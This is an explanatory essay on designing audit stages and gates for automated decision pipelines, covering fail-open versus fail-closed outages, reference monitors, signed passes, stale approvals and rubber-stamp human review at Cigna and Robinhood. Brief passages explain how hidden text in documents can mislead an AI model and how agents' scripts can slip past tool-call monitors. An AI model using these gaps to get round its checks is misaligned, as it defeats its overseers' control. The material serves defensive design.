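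The harm from unaudited decisions depends on which cases get no answer. An audit stage takes longer to read a long file, so long files are more likely to time out. If long files make up 500 of the 10,000 cases a day (5%) and 1.5% of them time out, they account for 7.5 of the 10 unaudited decisions, and the other 9,500 cases account for 2.5.

Long files also come from applicants with complicated finances, where mistakes are more likely. Say 8% of decisions on long files are defective, against 1% of the rest. The number of unaudited defects a day is

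7.5 × 0.08 + 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.625.

If timeouts were random, timed-out cases would have the same defect rate as all cases, 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%, and 10 unaudited decisions would contain 0.135 defects. The true figure is more than four and a half times as high, or about 228 defective decisions a year instead of 49. The difference is the covariance between timing out and being defective (a measure of how much two things vary together), multiplied by the number of cases. A lender that multiplies its average timeout rate by its average defect rate omits this term.

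A full outage is different because it affects short and long files alike. The 1,667 decisions from the four-hour outage would contain about 22 or 23 defects, roughly as many as 36 ordinary days of timeouts.

### Whether to stop by default

The argument for failing closed depends on three premises, none of which is true everywhere: an unaudited release does more harm than a delay, the cases with missing verdicts are the ones that most need checking, and unnoticed gaps last a long time.

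Holding a case that has no verdict is better than releasing it when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that the decision is defective, *H* is the harm of releasing a defective decision, and *D* is the harm of delaying a decision. This assumes that a later check would catch the defect. For the lender's timeouts, *p* is 6.25%, so holding is better if a defective decision does more than 16 times the harm of a delay. A refusal letter easily meets that condition, because a delay of a day or two does the applicant very little harm when the lender has 30 days to reply.

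A delay harms everyone in the queue, including the large majority whose decisions were fine. Two outages in 2025 illustrated this problem.

Google Cloud's Service Control component checks customers' requests against policies, including usage limits called quotas. On May 29, 2025, Google added code for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields entered the system on June 12. The policy spread to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly.

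Customers' requests were rejected worldwide. According to Google's early analysis, reprinted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, engineers restored service by bypassing the quota check. Most regions recovered within two hours. The worst-affected was one American region, where a database became overloaded. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports effects lasting past 6 p.m., more than seven hours after the outage began. In its full report, reprinted by the ticketing-software company Ventrata, Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check failed.

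Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of input features that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. A change in database permissions filled this file with duplicates, pushing it from its usual count of about 60 features past the software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The newer version of the traffic software then crashed, and visitors got error pages. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later.

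The older version kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots then blocked large numbers of real people, while customers who ignored the score noticed nothing. The software had substituted a made-up score for the missing one, so it neither failed open nor failed closed, and each customer's rules determined whether visitors got in. This may be the worst design for an audit stage, since the release step cannot detect that the audit result is missing.

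A second outage followed on December 5, again from a missing result. Engineers used an emergency switch to skip a set of test rules, and later code crashed when it looked for those rules' results. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) then promised to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" with "fail-open" error handling, and expected to let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare wrote that it should not have dropped traffic by default when the bot module failed.

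By May 2026 Cloudflare had taken a more careful position. It now uses the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale". If there is none, it chooses whether to fail open or closed based on whether reduced service is better than no service, and bot scoring fails open.

Both companies were probably right about these checks. If Google misses a quota check for an hour, some customers use more than their share. If Cloudflare misses a bot score, some bots get through to a website that has other defences. Neither check is critical, in that neither guards against harm that is hard to undo. Cloudflare's login product also failed in November, but it failed closed. Cloudflare pointed out that nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it, which is what customers would want from a login product.

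Cloudflare's change was also a trade-off, so it's not quite fair to call the old behaviour a mistake and the new one a correction. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, gives failing open or closed as an example of a trade-off between security and reliability. Cloudflare has given up some security for reliability, and some day an outage of its bot scoring will let through traffic that such an outage would once have stopped.

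The objection is stronger when a pipeline has many checks. If each of ten independent checks gives no answer 0.1% of the time, a fail-closed pipeline holds almost 1% of cases, or about 100 a day at the lender. Running a second copy of the audit stage doesn't help when the same fault stops both copies. Both would fail on only one case in a million if they failed independently, but a file that is too long for one copy is too long for the other, and Google's blank policy reached every region's copy within seconds.

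*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines governing AI agents as balancing successful task completion against the legal and other costs of running them. On that view, a company might accept a few unaudited actions to keep its agents working. But when an audit is mandatory, the operator has no authority to make that trade-off. If the lender's own policy imposed the check, its management can write an exception into the policy and take responsibility for it, whereas an engineer who leaves a default setting at "continue" makes the same exception without authority.

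**Audits tend to give no verdict on the cases that need checking.** The lender's long files are invented, but this kind of failure is common. The oversized log entries that block Vault come from unusually large requests, and the transactions missed at Metro Bank were not a random sample either. Checks tend to fail on inputs that their designers didn't expect, and people and models tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Anyone who can slow down a fail-open check also has some control over whether it applies.

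Still, this is an empirical claim and could be false. If the lender had a four-hour outage every month, outages would account for about 20,000 missing verdicts a year and timeouts for 3,650, so most missing verdicts would fall on ordinary cases. With *p* at 1.35%, a defective decision would have to do about 74 times the harm of a delay, rather than 16 times, for holding to be the better choice. If long files are the problem, allowing more time for them would help under either rule.

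The lender can find out by auditing the unanswered cases later and comparing their defect rate with that of the other cases. A fail-closed pipeline makes this easy because it holds the unanswered cases in a queue. A fail-open pipeline allows it only if each unanswered case is marked as it goes out, and any defects will have reached the applicants before the later audit.

Later failures support Saltzer and Schroeder's point about complaints. When Cloudflare's software began returning error pages in November 2025, an automated test detected the problem within three minutes. The failures at TD Bank, Metro and Starling silently let cases through, and they went on for years.

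With a fail-open stage, the lender could still raise an alarm whenever the number of missing verdicts is unusually high. If 10 a day is normal and they occur independently, 20 or more will occur by chance on only about one day in 290, so an alarm set at 20 would rarely be false. If a new file format then added five missing verdicts a day, the alarm would have about a 12% chance of going off each day, and the lender would learn of the fault in about eight days on average instead of several years.

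This answers the premise well if someone responds to the alarm, which one of Citigroup's monitoring teams failed to do. When a stage fails closed, the lender can also notice the fault from unsent letters and waiting applicants.

If an audit stage often holds up business, an engineer will eventually be told to get work moving again, and the quickest way is to switch the stage off. Google recovered from its June 2025 outage by bypassing the check that had failed. A fail-closed stage therefore lasts only if missing verdicts are rare and someone deals with the held cases quickly.

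The lender's audit stage should fail closed, because all three premises hold well enough: a delay does little harm, the timeouts happen on the worst files, and one person could review the 10 held cases a day in about half an hour, at three minutes each. After an outage, the stage can run again on the 1,667 waiting cases.

### When waiting does harm

In other fields, holding a decision can be as harmful as getting it wrong. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the actions an AI assistant proposes when coordinating hospital care, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility. Delays in finding a place keep patients in hospital longer, and approval paperwork takes doctors about fourteen hours a week, which delays their response to serious adverse events.

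ClinGuard fails closed, which means that unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval. It can approve a proposed action, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it to a person. Hospitals can adjust how strict it is for each kind of task, but they cannot change the rule about uncertainty. Every type of task must also have a named owner and a route for escalation, so that patients are not left waiting indefinitely when an action is not approved.

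Wu and colleagues set stricter thresholds for more acute cases, because missing an error there is more dangerous. But waiting may also be most dangerous in these cases, and a stricter check holds more of them. Whether the added safety is worth the delay depends on how fast the named person responds at night. There is no evidence on this yet, because ClinGuard is a proof of concept that has run only on past hospital records.

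Holding a decision until it has been checked can protect or harm a person, depending largely on what happens to them while they wait. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the decision that needed a check was the cancellation of a benefit. If the system had held each cancellation until an official had considered it, the payments would have continued, and each day of waiting would have cost the government about A$52 per person, based on the average repayment. But if an agency holds the approval of a new claim because the check is down, someone with no income stays without one.

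Holding suits decisions that can wait, like the lender's letters, as long as the hold has a time limit. If the lender holds a letter for 31 days, it avoids an audit bypass but misses the deadline for notifying the applicant.

If a person already receives something, the pipeline can maintain the last safe state. The agency keeps paying last month's benefit, and the hospital continues the dose a doctor has already approved while the check on a new dose is down. The new decision fails closed because it does not take effect without an audit.

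Reverting the audit stage itself to an older configuration, as in Cloudflare's "fail stale", is riskier. A bot model from yesterday is nearly as good as today's, but yesterday's credit policy may no longer be in force, in which case a pass under it would be invalid. The lender can use the older rules only if it knows that nothing relevant has changed.

A person with no earlier state to fall back on needs a limited service while the audit is unresolved. An agency could pay a new claimant a small advance while her claim waits, and a hospital could give the first dose of a treatment on a doctor's signature. The policy has to set these limits before a failure happens, so that the advance or dose is either a separate decision with its own check or an authorised override, rather than an improvised way round the audit.

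Any fallback also becomes less safe with time. On July 18, 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with the system that controls it. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, the network failed open as designed, and at 7:39 a.m. engineers saw no effect on customers. At 7:50 the network's layout changed, and traffic began to take poor routes and cause congestion. The fallback was harmless only while conditions stayed as they were when contact was lost. Similarly, an agency can safely keep paying a benefit at last month's rate only until the claimant's circumstances change, such as when they find a job or have a child.

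## How to build a pipeline that cannot go around its audit

A fail-closed audit stage can hold only the decisions that reach it. Suppose the invented lender has made its stage fail-closed, so the 10 decisions a day that get no verdict now wait in a queue. Customer-service staff have a tool for resending lost letters, and they now also use it to send new letters when an applicant is on the phone. If 1% of the 10,000 daily decisions go out this way, 100 decisions a day bypass the audit, ten times as many as the fail-closed stage now holds. The stage's figures don't include them because it never received them.

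The lender could add a check to the resend tool, but somebody will eventually build another tool. It is safer to block the release of any letter that has not passed the audit, whatever route it takes.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a check that users cannot bypass, called a "reference monitor". It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The monitor compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, it always runs, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

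The monitor must always run. Anderson wrote that if some programs are exempt from it, they count as part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and fully testable. By that standard, the lender's resend tool is part of its audit, and so is any script an engineer can use to turn off the check.

Anderson showed why a monitor's size matters, using a Honeywell computer of the time as an example. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor in those cases, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

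Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement to check every access to every object "complete mediation". They also argued for keeping the mechanism small, because a flaw that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use. Normal users don't try such paths, so somebody has to find the flaw by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code.

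An audit stage is usually large and may include a language model, a database of policies and a team of reviewers, which makes it hard to verify completely. The solution is to separate the audit, which judges the decision, from a gate, a short program that releases the decision only if it finds a valid pass. Only the gate then has to be simple enough to verify completely. The audit can still be wrong sometimes, but its mistakes count as audit errors rather than bypasses.

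The gate should be ordinary software, not a language model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of AI agents as operating systems, points out that a rule in a prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is meant to control, so that text can override it. A second model used as a monitor has the same weakness if it reads text the agent controls. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) therefore let the model only propose an action from a fixed list. Ordinary software decides whether to allow the action, and a trusted adapter carries it out.

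With this arrangement, text hidden in an applicant's documents might mislead the model that drafts letters, but it can't make the gate accept a missing pass. It could still mislead a model inside the audit, and the gate would accept the resulting pass. Bhattarai and Vu promise only that forbidden actions won't run, and an authorised action can still do harm.

### Closing the other routes

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies complete mediation to AI agents and states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. The most direct way to ensure this is to give the gate the only credential that can release a decision. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, the target systems reject every credential except the broker's. The lender could likewise have its mailing service accept only the gate's credential. The resend tool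 would then lose its own login and have to submit letters to the gate like everything else.

A network can enforce the same restriction. The software in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses the operating system's kernel to let an agent's tools connect only to the gate's network address. *Kairos* (2026) also puts its monitor at the edge of the agent's environment. A monitor on tool calls detects only the actions that the agent declares. If the agent runs a script that opens its own connection, such a monitor may detect only that the script started.

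None of these measures proves that every route is closed. The guarantee in *Stop Means Stop* assumes that every operation with an outside effect must wait for the gate. The network settings are meant to ensure this, but no proof covers them. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a specification for high-risk AI actions, likewise assumes that the deployment has no other paths. The lender can't prove that no forgotten server still has the old mailing password, but it can change the password, which is quicker than finding the server.

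The gate's client software may also contain a hidden route around the gate. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a gate for AI agents, warns against a fail-open fallback inside ordinary retry logic, such as code that tries the gate three times and then sends the letter directly. It allows emergency paths only if they have separate authority, a defined scope and a record of each use. The lender can meet these conditions by sending overrides through the gate as well. The gate would then accept only a signed pass or an override signed by a credit officer.

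The signature matters because other software can easily set a bare "passed" field. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) uses signed evidence in an example about prescribing a controlled drug. The AI agent declares a proposed action and receives a random identifier for that request. It then collects statements from separate services that hold the patient's record, check for drug interactions and confirm the prescriber's licence. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, and the service signs all of it with its own key. A central hub refuses the request if any statement is missing, expired, wrongly signed or issued for another request. The agent can't forge a statement because it doesn't have the services' keys.

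The lender also has to tie each pass to the exact letter. Its software can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the letter changes, and the audit stage can include the hash in the signed pass. The gate for passes then needs only a few lines:

```
if (signature_is_valid(proof)
        and proof.verdict == PASS
        and proof.case == letter.case
        and proof.hash == hash(letter)
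        and proof.policy == policy_in_force()
        and now() < proof.expiry
        and not already_used(proof)):
    send(letter)
else:
    hold(letter)
```

In an earlier example, a formatting step changed "insufficient bank references" to a stock phrase after the audit. With a hash check, the gate would hold that letter because the hash would no longer match, and the lender would soon move its formatting before the audit. The hash should cover the final file that goes to the printer, including the address, and the audit has to examine that same file. If the audit reads a separate text version, a matching hash doesn't show that the file sent to the printer was checked.

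### A design from a working pipeline

Guda and colleagues combined many of these ideas in the identity-checking pipeline for consumer credit described earlier. A coordinating agent directs other agents that verify identity documents, fetch credit-bureau data, find the applicable bank-payment rules and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. It then recommends passing the applicant, sending them to a reviewer or rejecting them, and gives reasons.

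The design requires five properties of every case, which Guda and colleagues call control invariants:

- Every step carries the same case identifier, and the numbered steps have no gaps.
- Agents use only the tools allowed for their role and task.
- Every policy applied is approved and in effect at the time.
- The language model receives selected fields without personal data, never a raw document.
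- The case identifier alone is enough to reconstruct the basis of the decision, including the tools, the policy, the redaction and the factors.

Suppose an agent requests a credit file. The software attaches the case identifier, a hash of the data and a reference to the policy. It then checks whether this agent may use this tool for this case, whether the data may cross the boundary involved, and whether the policy evidence is valid. If any check fails, the software logs the refusal and sends the whole case to a person. If all three pass, it logs the start of the call, runs the tool, and logs the finish with hashes of the input and output. Because the software logs the start before it runs the tool, a crash during the call still leaves a start entry with no matching finish entry.

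After the agents reach a decision, the software fetches every event with that case identifier and returns one of three results:

| Result | When the software returns it |
|---|---|
| FAILED | There are no events, the numbering has a gap, an event is malformed, or a model call lacks a redaction record or contains personal data |
| INCOMPLETE | There is no policy, decision or tool call, the events don't form a connected chain, or a remaining check of the five properties fails |
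| COMPLETE | None of these problems is present |

The pipeline saves the decision only if the audit result is COMPLETE. Otherwise the case goes to a person. Guda and colleagues define INCOMPLETE as missing evidence with no proven violation, yet their procedure also returns it when an agent has used a tool outside its role. The case is held either way, but a reviewer who sees INCOMPLETE after a tool violation might waste time looking for a missing document.

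Guda and colleagues prove that if every tool call and model call goes through the controlled path, this procedure's final check returns COMPLETE exactly when the case has all five properties required for compliance. An examiner could therefore establish compliance from the case number alone.

The proof is short, because the procedure tests for those same properties one after another. *Stop Means Stop* anticipates the obvious complaint about its own theorem, which is that a gate enforcing certain rules has merely been shown to enforce them. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the assumptions, of which Guda and colleagues list five:

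| Assumption | How it can fail | Why COMPLETE can then be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool and model call uses the controlled path | A script calls the credit bureau directly | The log has no trace of the call |
| The log records every field that the checks need | Nobody thought to record which permission a tool used | A check with nothing to test can succeed |
| The sources behind the checks are correct | Someone gives an agent too broad a role or mislabels a policy | The check uses the wrong standard |
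| Redaction takes place where the data is allowed to be | The redaction service runs in another jurisdiction | The data crossed the border before redaction |
| Nobody can alter the log | Someone rewrites an event | The log describes something that didn't happen |

Even if all five hold, the theorem guarantees only that the software can reconstruct a decision. A perfectly documented decision can still be wrong.

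The retired verification rule described earlier shows how the assumption about sources can fail. It was still the latest approved version, so cases decided under it could have come back COMPLETE. Guda and colleagues would now prioritize the dates set by the compliance team.

Their paper gives two conflicting accounts of this failure. One is that waiting for human sign-off caused it, and the other is that the team added the sign-off step afterwards to fix it. The first is more plausible, because a slow sign-off leaves an old policy as the latest approved one.

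Internal audit also found that nobody could match the logs of tool calls to cases, because the tools had no field for a case identifier. The team had to add the field to every existing tool and test each tool again. Guda and colleagues conclude that developers have to design auditability into a tool before they build it. Anderson reached much the same conclusion about security in 1972, and thought systems had little chance of becoming secure by retrofit.

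The previous process, which mixed manual work and fixed rules, handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. The new pipeline finished most cases the same day, but about one in five went to a person and took up to a week, so some of those may have been slower than before. The pipeline improved speed and traceability, but Guda and colleagues give no error rates for either process, so any effect on accuracy is unknown.

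About one in nine applicants never became cases because the product required two working contact channels, such as a phone number and an email address, and they had only one. If the shares apply to the same population, about 71% of all applicants (8/9 × 4/5) got a same-day result. Applicants turned away at the start have no case identifier, so even complete case records leave them out.

All of this comes from one deployment, described by the people who built it, and its operational records are confidential. They have published a reference version that runs on invented data, with tests that generate random cases and confirm that COMPLETE appears exactly when it should. The tests are good evidence that the procedure behaves as stated in the theorem, but they can't confirm what happened in production.

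### Approvals that go stale

A pass can be valid when the audit stage signs it but wrong by the time the pipeline acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) gives the example of a software agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200.

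Checking the amount again just before payment would catch this. Their other example is harder to catch. A senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the guidelines on an $8.2 million commercial property and approves the policy. An inspector then reports a fourth exception. The underwriter's authority hasn't changed and the approval is still on file, so a check for a valid approval would pass. But the approval doesn't cover the fourth exception, which the underwriter never saw.

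An expiry time on each audit pass limits this problem. Suppose something relevant changes in 2% of the lender's refusal cases each day, for example because a credit bureau corrects a file. If all 5,000 refusal letters wait six hours between audit and release, about 25 a day are mailed with an outdated pass. If passes expire after five minutes, this happens at most about once every three days, but the lender has to run the audit just before mailing. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an expiry time limits the risk without removing it.

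Bhadane and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which any relevant change voids the permission to proceed. With each decision, their controller stores every input it used, including amounts, deadlines, policy versions and the approver's authority. New events go into a log, and if one changes a stored input, the controller has to decide again. This holds even if the value changes back, so if the estimate rises to $7,200 and then returns to $4,800, the claim still needs a new decision.

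The component that makes the payment holds the credentials and checks with the controller immediately before paying that the permission is still current. No new event may enter the log between that check and the payment. Otherwise, an estimate could arrive after the check and the payment would still go through under the old permission.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the rule on 42 scripted cases, comparing it with a system that approves an action once without rechecking it. Later events invalidated 15 approvals. The rule caught all 15 and stopped 14 of the actions. The remaining action had already gone out when the change arrived and had to be compensated for. The simpler system caught none of the 15. Under the rule, 14 of 43 proposed actions went to a person, up from 5.

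The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, and the simpler system was bound to miss every change. They acknowledge that software that rechecks policy just before acting could catch many of the same problems. The test therefore shows that the rule works as specified, but gives little idea of how much the rule would add to a good final check.

How well this works depends largely on which changes count as relevant. In five further cases full of irrelevant events, a version that reacted to any change made 74 repeat decisions, while the version that looked only at stored inputs made none. But if the designers leave an input off the list, a stale approval stays in place when that input changes. The lender needs to list only the factors behind the refusal, the step that produced it and the policy version, because its audit checks only whether the reasons are true and the policy is current.

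### Several gates

Many decisions have to pass more than one check. The order of the checks doesn't affect the result if they only accept or reject, but it can if one of them also fixes the problems it finds.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) simulates an agent that orders stock, with three gates that check its authority, its budget and the data behind each order. When the data gate finds a bad price, it can substitute a trusted one. In one order, the bad price gives a total of 31.06, below the authority limit of 35.54, but the corrected price raises the total to 40.02. If all three gates check the original order at once, the authority gate approves 31.06 and the agent then spends 40.02.

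The remedy is to make the fixes, recalculate everything that depends on them, and have every gate check the final version, including any gate that made a fix. The lender has the same problem if a privacy check deletes a phrase from a refusal letter after the reason check has approved the letter. If each approval includes a hash of the letter, the deletion automatically invalidates the earlier approval, and the reason check has to run again.

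In 30 simulated runs with this procedure, no order that went ahead violated any gate, and the gates held no order that was clean, authorised and within budget. In a scenario built to expose the flaw in judging everything once, that approach let through 239 decisions that broke a limit in one run of 10,164.

The sequence of the fixes also matters. Besanson's budget gate can shrink an order to fit the money left, but if it does so before the data gate has corrected the price, it uses the wrong price. In 86 of 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, the result depended on which fix came first. Besanson concludes that the sequence is part of the policy, so an organisation has to document it and track changes to it.

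Combining the gates into one weighted score is also risky, because good results on two checks can outweigh a failure on the third. Each of the three gates can give five responses, which makes 125 combinations, and at least one gate holds the order in 98 of them. With one choice of weights and threshold, a weighted score released 48 of those 98. The lender should therefore avoid a "compliance score" for its letters if each check is mandatory.

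**A perfectly enforced audit still misses errors that its checks cannot detect.** Besanson also planted "plausible outliers", wrong values that look believable. The gates detected none, alone or together. In one run, all 329 went through, as did 185 records with no information about where they came from. Combined gates catch only the errors that at least one of them can catch alone.

Undetected errors can also spread. The data gate takes its replacement values from data it has already accepted, so a plausible wrong price can later become the "correction" for another order. This happened about 15 times per run in the daily ordering simulation. When the gate reused a value only after three consistent readings, it happened about once every five runs. The lender would face the same risk if its audit filled in missing data from old credit files just because they had passed.

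These are simulations with real retail data, invented metadata and planted errors. They show how gates can interfere with one another, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in working systems.

### A bottleneck and a single point of failure

The single gate that every decision passes through needn't be slow. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports that the core of a policy engine for agents made each decision in under ten microseconds. At that speed, the lender's 10,000 daily decisions would take less than a tenth of a second in total. This covers only applying the rules, and the audit that produces the pass takes much longer. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that gathering several signed statements may be too burdensome for routine, high-volume work. A few seconds' delay would matter on a trading desk, but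 not to the lender, which has 30 days to notify applicants.

Guda and colleagues argue that outside services limit how many automated cases a pipeline can handle. If a credit bureau allows 60 calls a minute and each case needs two, the pipeline can handle at most 30 cases a minute. An agent with access to tools it doesn't need may make extra calls and lower that limit, so restricting its tools can make the pipeline faster. They derived this result but did not measure it.

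An agent can also keep working while it waits for a check. *Kairos* applies a proposed change to a copy that only the agent can see, and checks the change before applying it outside the copy. If the monitor rejects the change, it has to notify the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the change had taken effect.

An outage is a more serious problem, because nothing goes out while the gate is down. The lender can run several copies of the gate, but they need a shared record of which passes have been used. Otherwise, two gates could each accept the same pass. *ZeroGate* points out that copying its database doesn't provide this shared record. A duplicate letter would probably only confuse an applicant, but a duplicate payment is harder to put right.

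The gate could also fail by letting everything through. Suppose the lender instead had ten release tools, each handling a tenth of the decisions with its own check, and that any check, including the gate's, had an independent 1% chance of being broken in a given year. The chance that at least one of the ten checks is broken would be about 9.6%, compared with 1% for the single gate, but each broken check would expose only a tenth of the decisions, while a broken gate would expose them all. The expected number of unaudited decisions is the same. A single gate is better only if it is more reliable than the ten checks would be, or if the lender finds the fault sooner. Both are likely if the gate is small, since the lender can examine one short program much more thoroughly than ten, and can test the route that every decision takes by sending a single letter with a deliberate mistake.

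Requiring signatures from several independent services reduces the damage from one stolen key. It doesn't help if someone takes over the gate, which holds the release credential and can skip the signature check. If the lender has the mailing service verify the signatures too, control of the gate alone is not enough to send a letter.

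## Human review as the audit and as the fallback

A gate that accepts only signed passes still depends on whoever signs them. In some pipelines, a person is the mandatory audit stage and must approve every decision of a certain kind. In others, software does the checking and sends the cases it stops to a person. In either role, the reviewer can sign without checking anything. The records then look in order, with a name, a time and a pass for every case. But each decision signed this way has bypassed its audit, because a pass is invalid if the reviewer examined nothing.

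### Denials signed in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the refusal first. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled this step. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, one of Cigna's company doctors. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

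That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 50,000 hours, equivalent to more than 150 doctors working full-time for the two months.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials alone leaves little time for review. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. Even if she had reviewed claims for eight hours a day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

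One of her denials was for a $350 vitamin D blood test. The patient, a doctor, appealed. The test had found a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, though documenting one would normally require a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it, and Cigna paid. Few patients reach an outside review. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

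Cigna told Hilton (2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*) that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". It also said the review doesn't deny anyone care, because it happens after treatment. Cigna's lawyers wrote in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), that directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial.

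Even on this account, the director had mostly the same facts as the matching software. She could confirm that the procedure and the diagnosis did not match, but could not find out why this patient needed the test. Cigna says its directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence of medical necessity, which suggests that the evidence usually arrived after the decision, if at all.

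Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the promise plainly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm and having the director push the button. He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California law, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

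The ruling came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so it doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way. Judge Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had never reviewed their cases.

A fourth plaintiff left in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), and two remain. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and May 17, 2027 as the deadline for all motions. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. As of August 2026, the California court had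 not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

### One supervisor and millions of accounts

Robinhood, an American share-trading app, used algorithms to decide which customers could trade options, a risky kind of contract. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, called them "option account approval bots" when it announced its 2021 settlement with the company. Robinhood's licensed supervisors, known as principals, gave the bots only limited oversight, and the company approved thousands of customers who did not meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained red flags.

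According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Robinhood's $70 Million FINRA Penalty* (2021), a customer the bots had refused could reapply minutes later with different answers and get approved. For years, Robinhood's staff reviewed 20 applications a week. The company later raised this to 500, but the reviewers checked only whether the bots had worked correctly, not whether the applicant should be trading options. A bot that correctly applied a bad rule would therefore pass the review.

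Faegre Drinker also notes that a single principal approved more than half of 5.5 million new customer accounts. At ten seconds each, those approvals would take about 7,600 hours, or almost four years of full-time work.

FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges. The penalty also covered misleading information and long outages, so it is weak evidence of how seriously FINRA took the approvals alone.

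### What a meaningful review requires

An organisation can test whether human review is "meaningful". The reviewer has to see the evidence, have time to read it, be free to refuse approval, and sometimes do so.

| Condition | How the lender could test it |
|---|---|
| She sees the evidence | Show a colleague only what is on the reviewer's screen, and find out whether the colleague can spot a known error |
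| She has time | Divide the hours worked by the cases signed, and compare the result with a timed careful review |
| She can refuse | Trace her last ten refusals: did the letters stay on hold, and did her manager mark her down for them? |
| She sometimes refuses | Compare how often she refuses good letters with how often she refuses bad ones |

If the allegations against Cigna are true, its reviews failed the first two tests. The last test requires a comparison because a reviewer who often refuses may still be refusing the wrong cases. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants had a system designed to be fair,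 while others had a generic one that discriminated. The conference paper on the experiment reports that the 1,411 participants were equally likely to follow either one.

An early account by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) described the participants as largely ignoring the AI's advice, so blind obedience doesn't explain this result. They often disagreed with the AI, but no more often when its advice was discriminatory. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

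Under the earlier test based on Bayes' rule, if a reviewer approves good and bad recommendations equally often, their approval is no evidence that a recommendation is free of discrimination. This result may not fully apply to the lender. Discrimination is hard to detect in a single recommendation because it shows up across many, but a reviewer with the right file can see that a letter gives the wrong reason.

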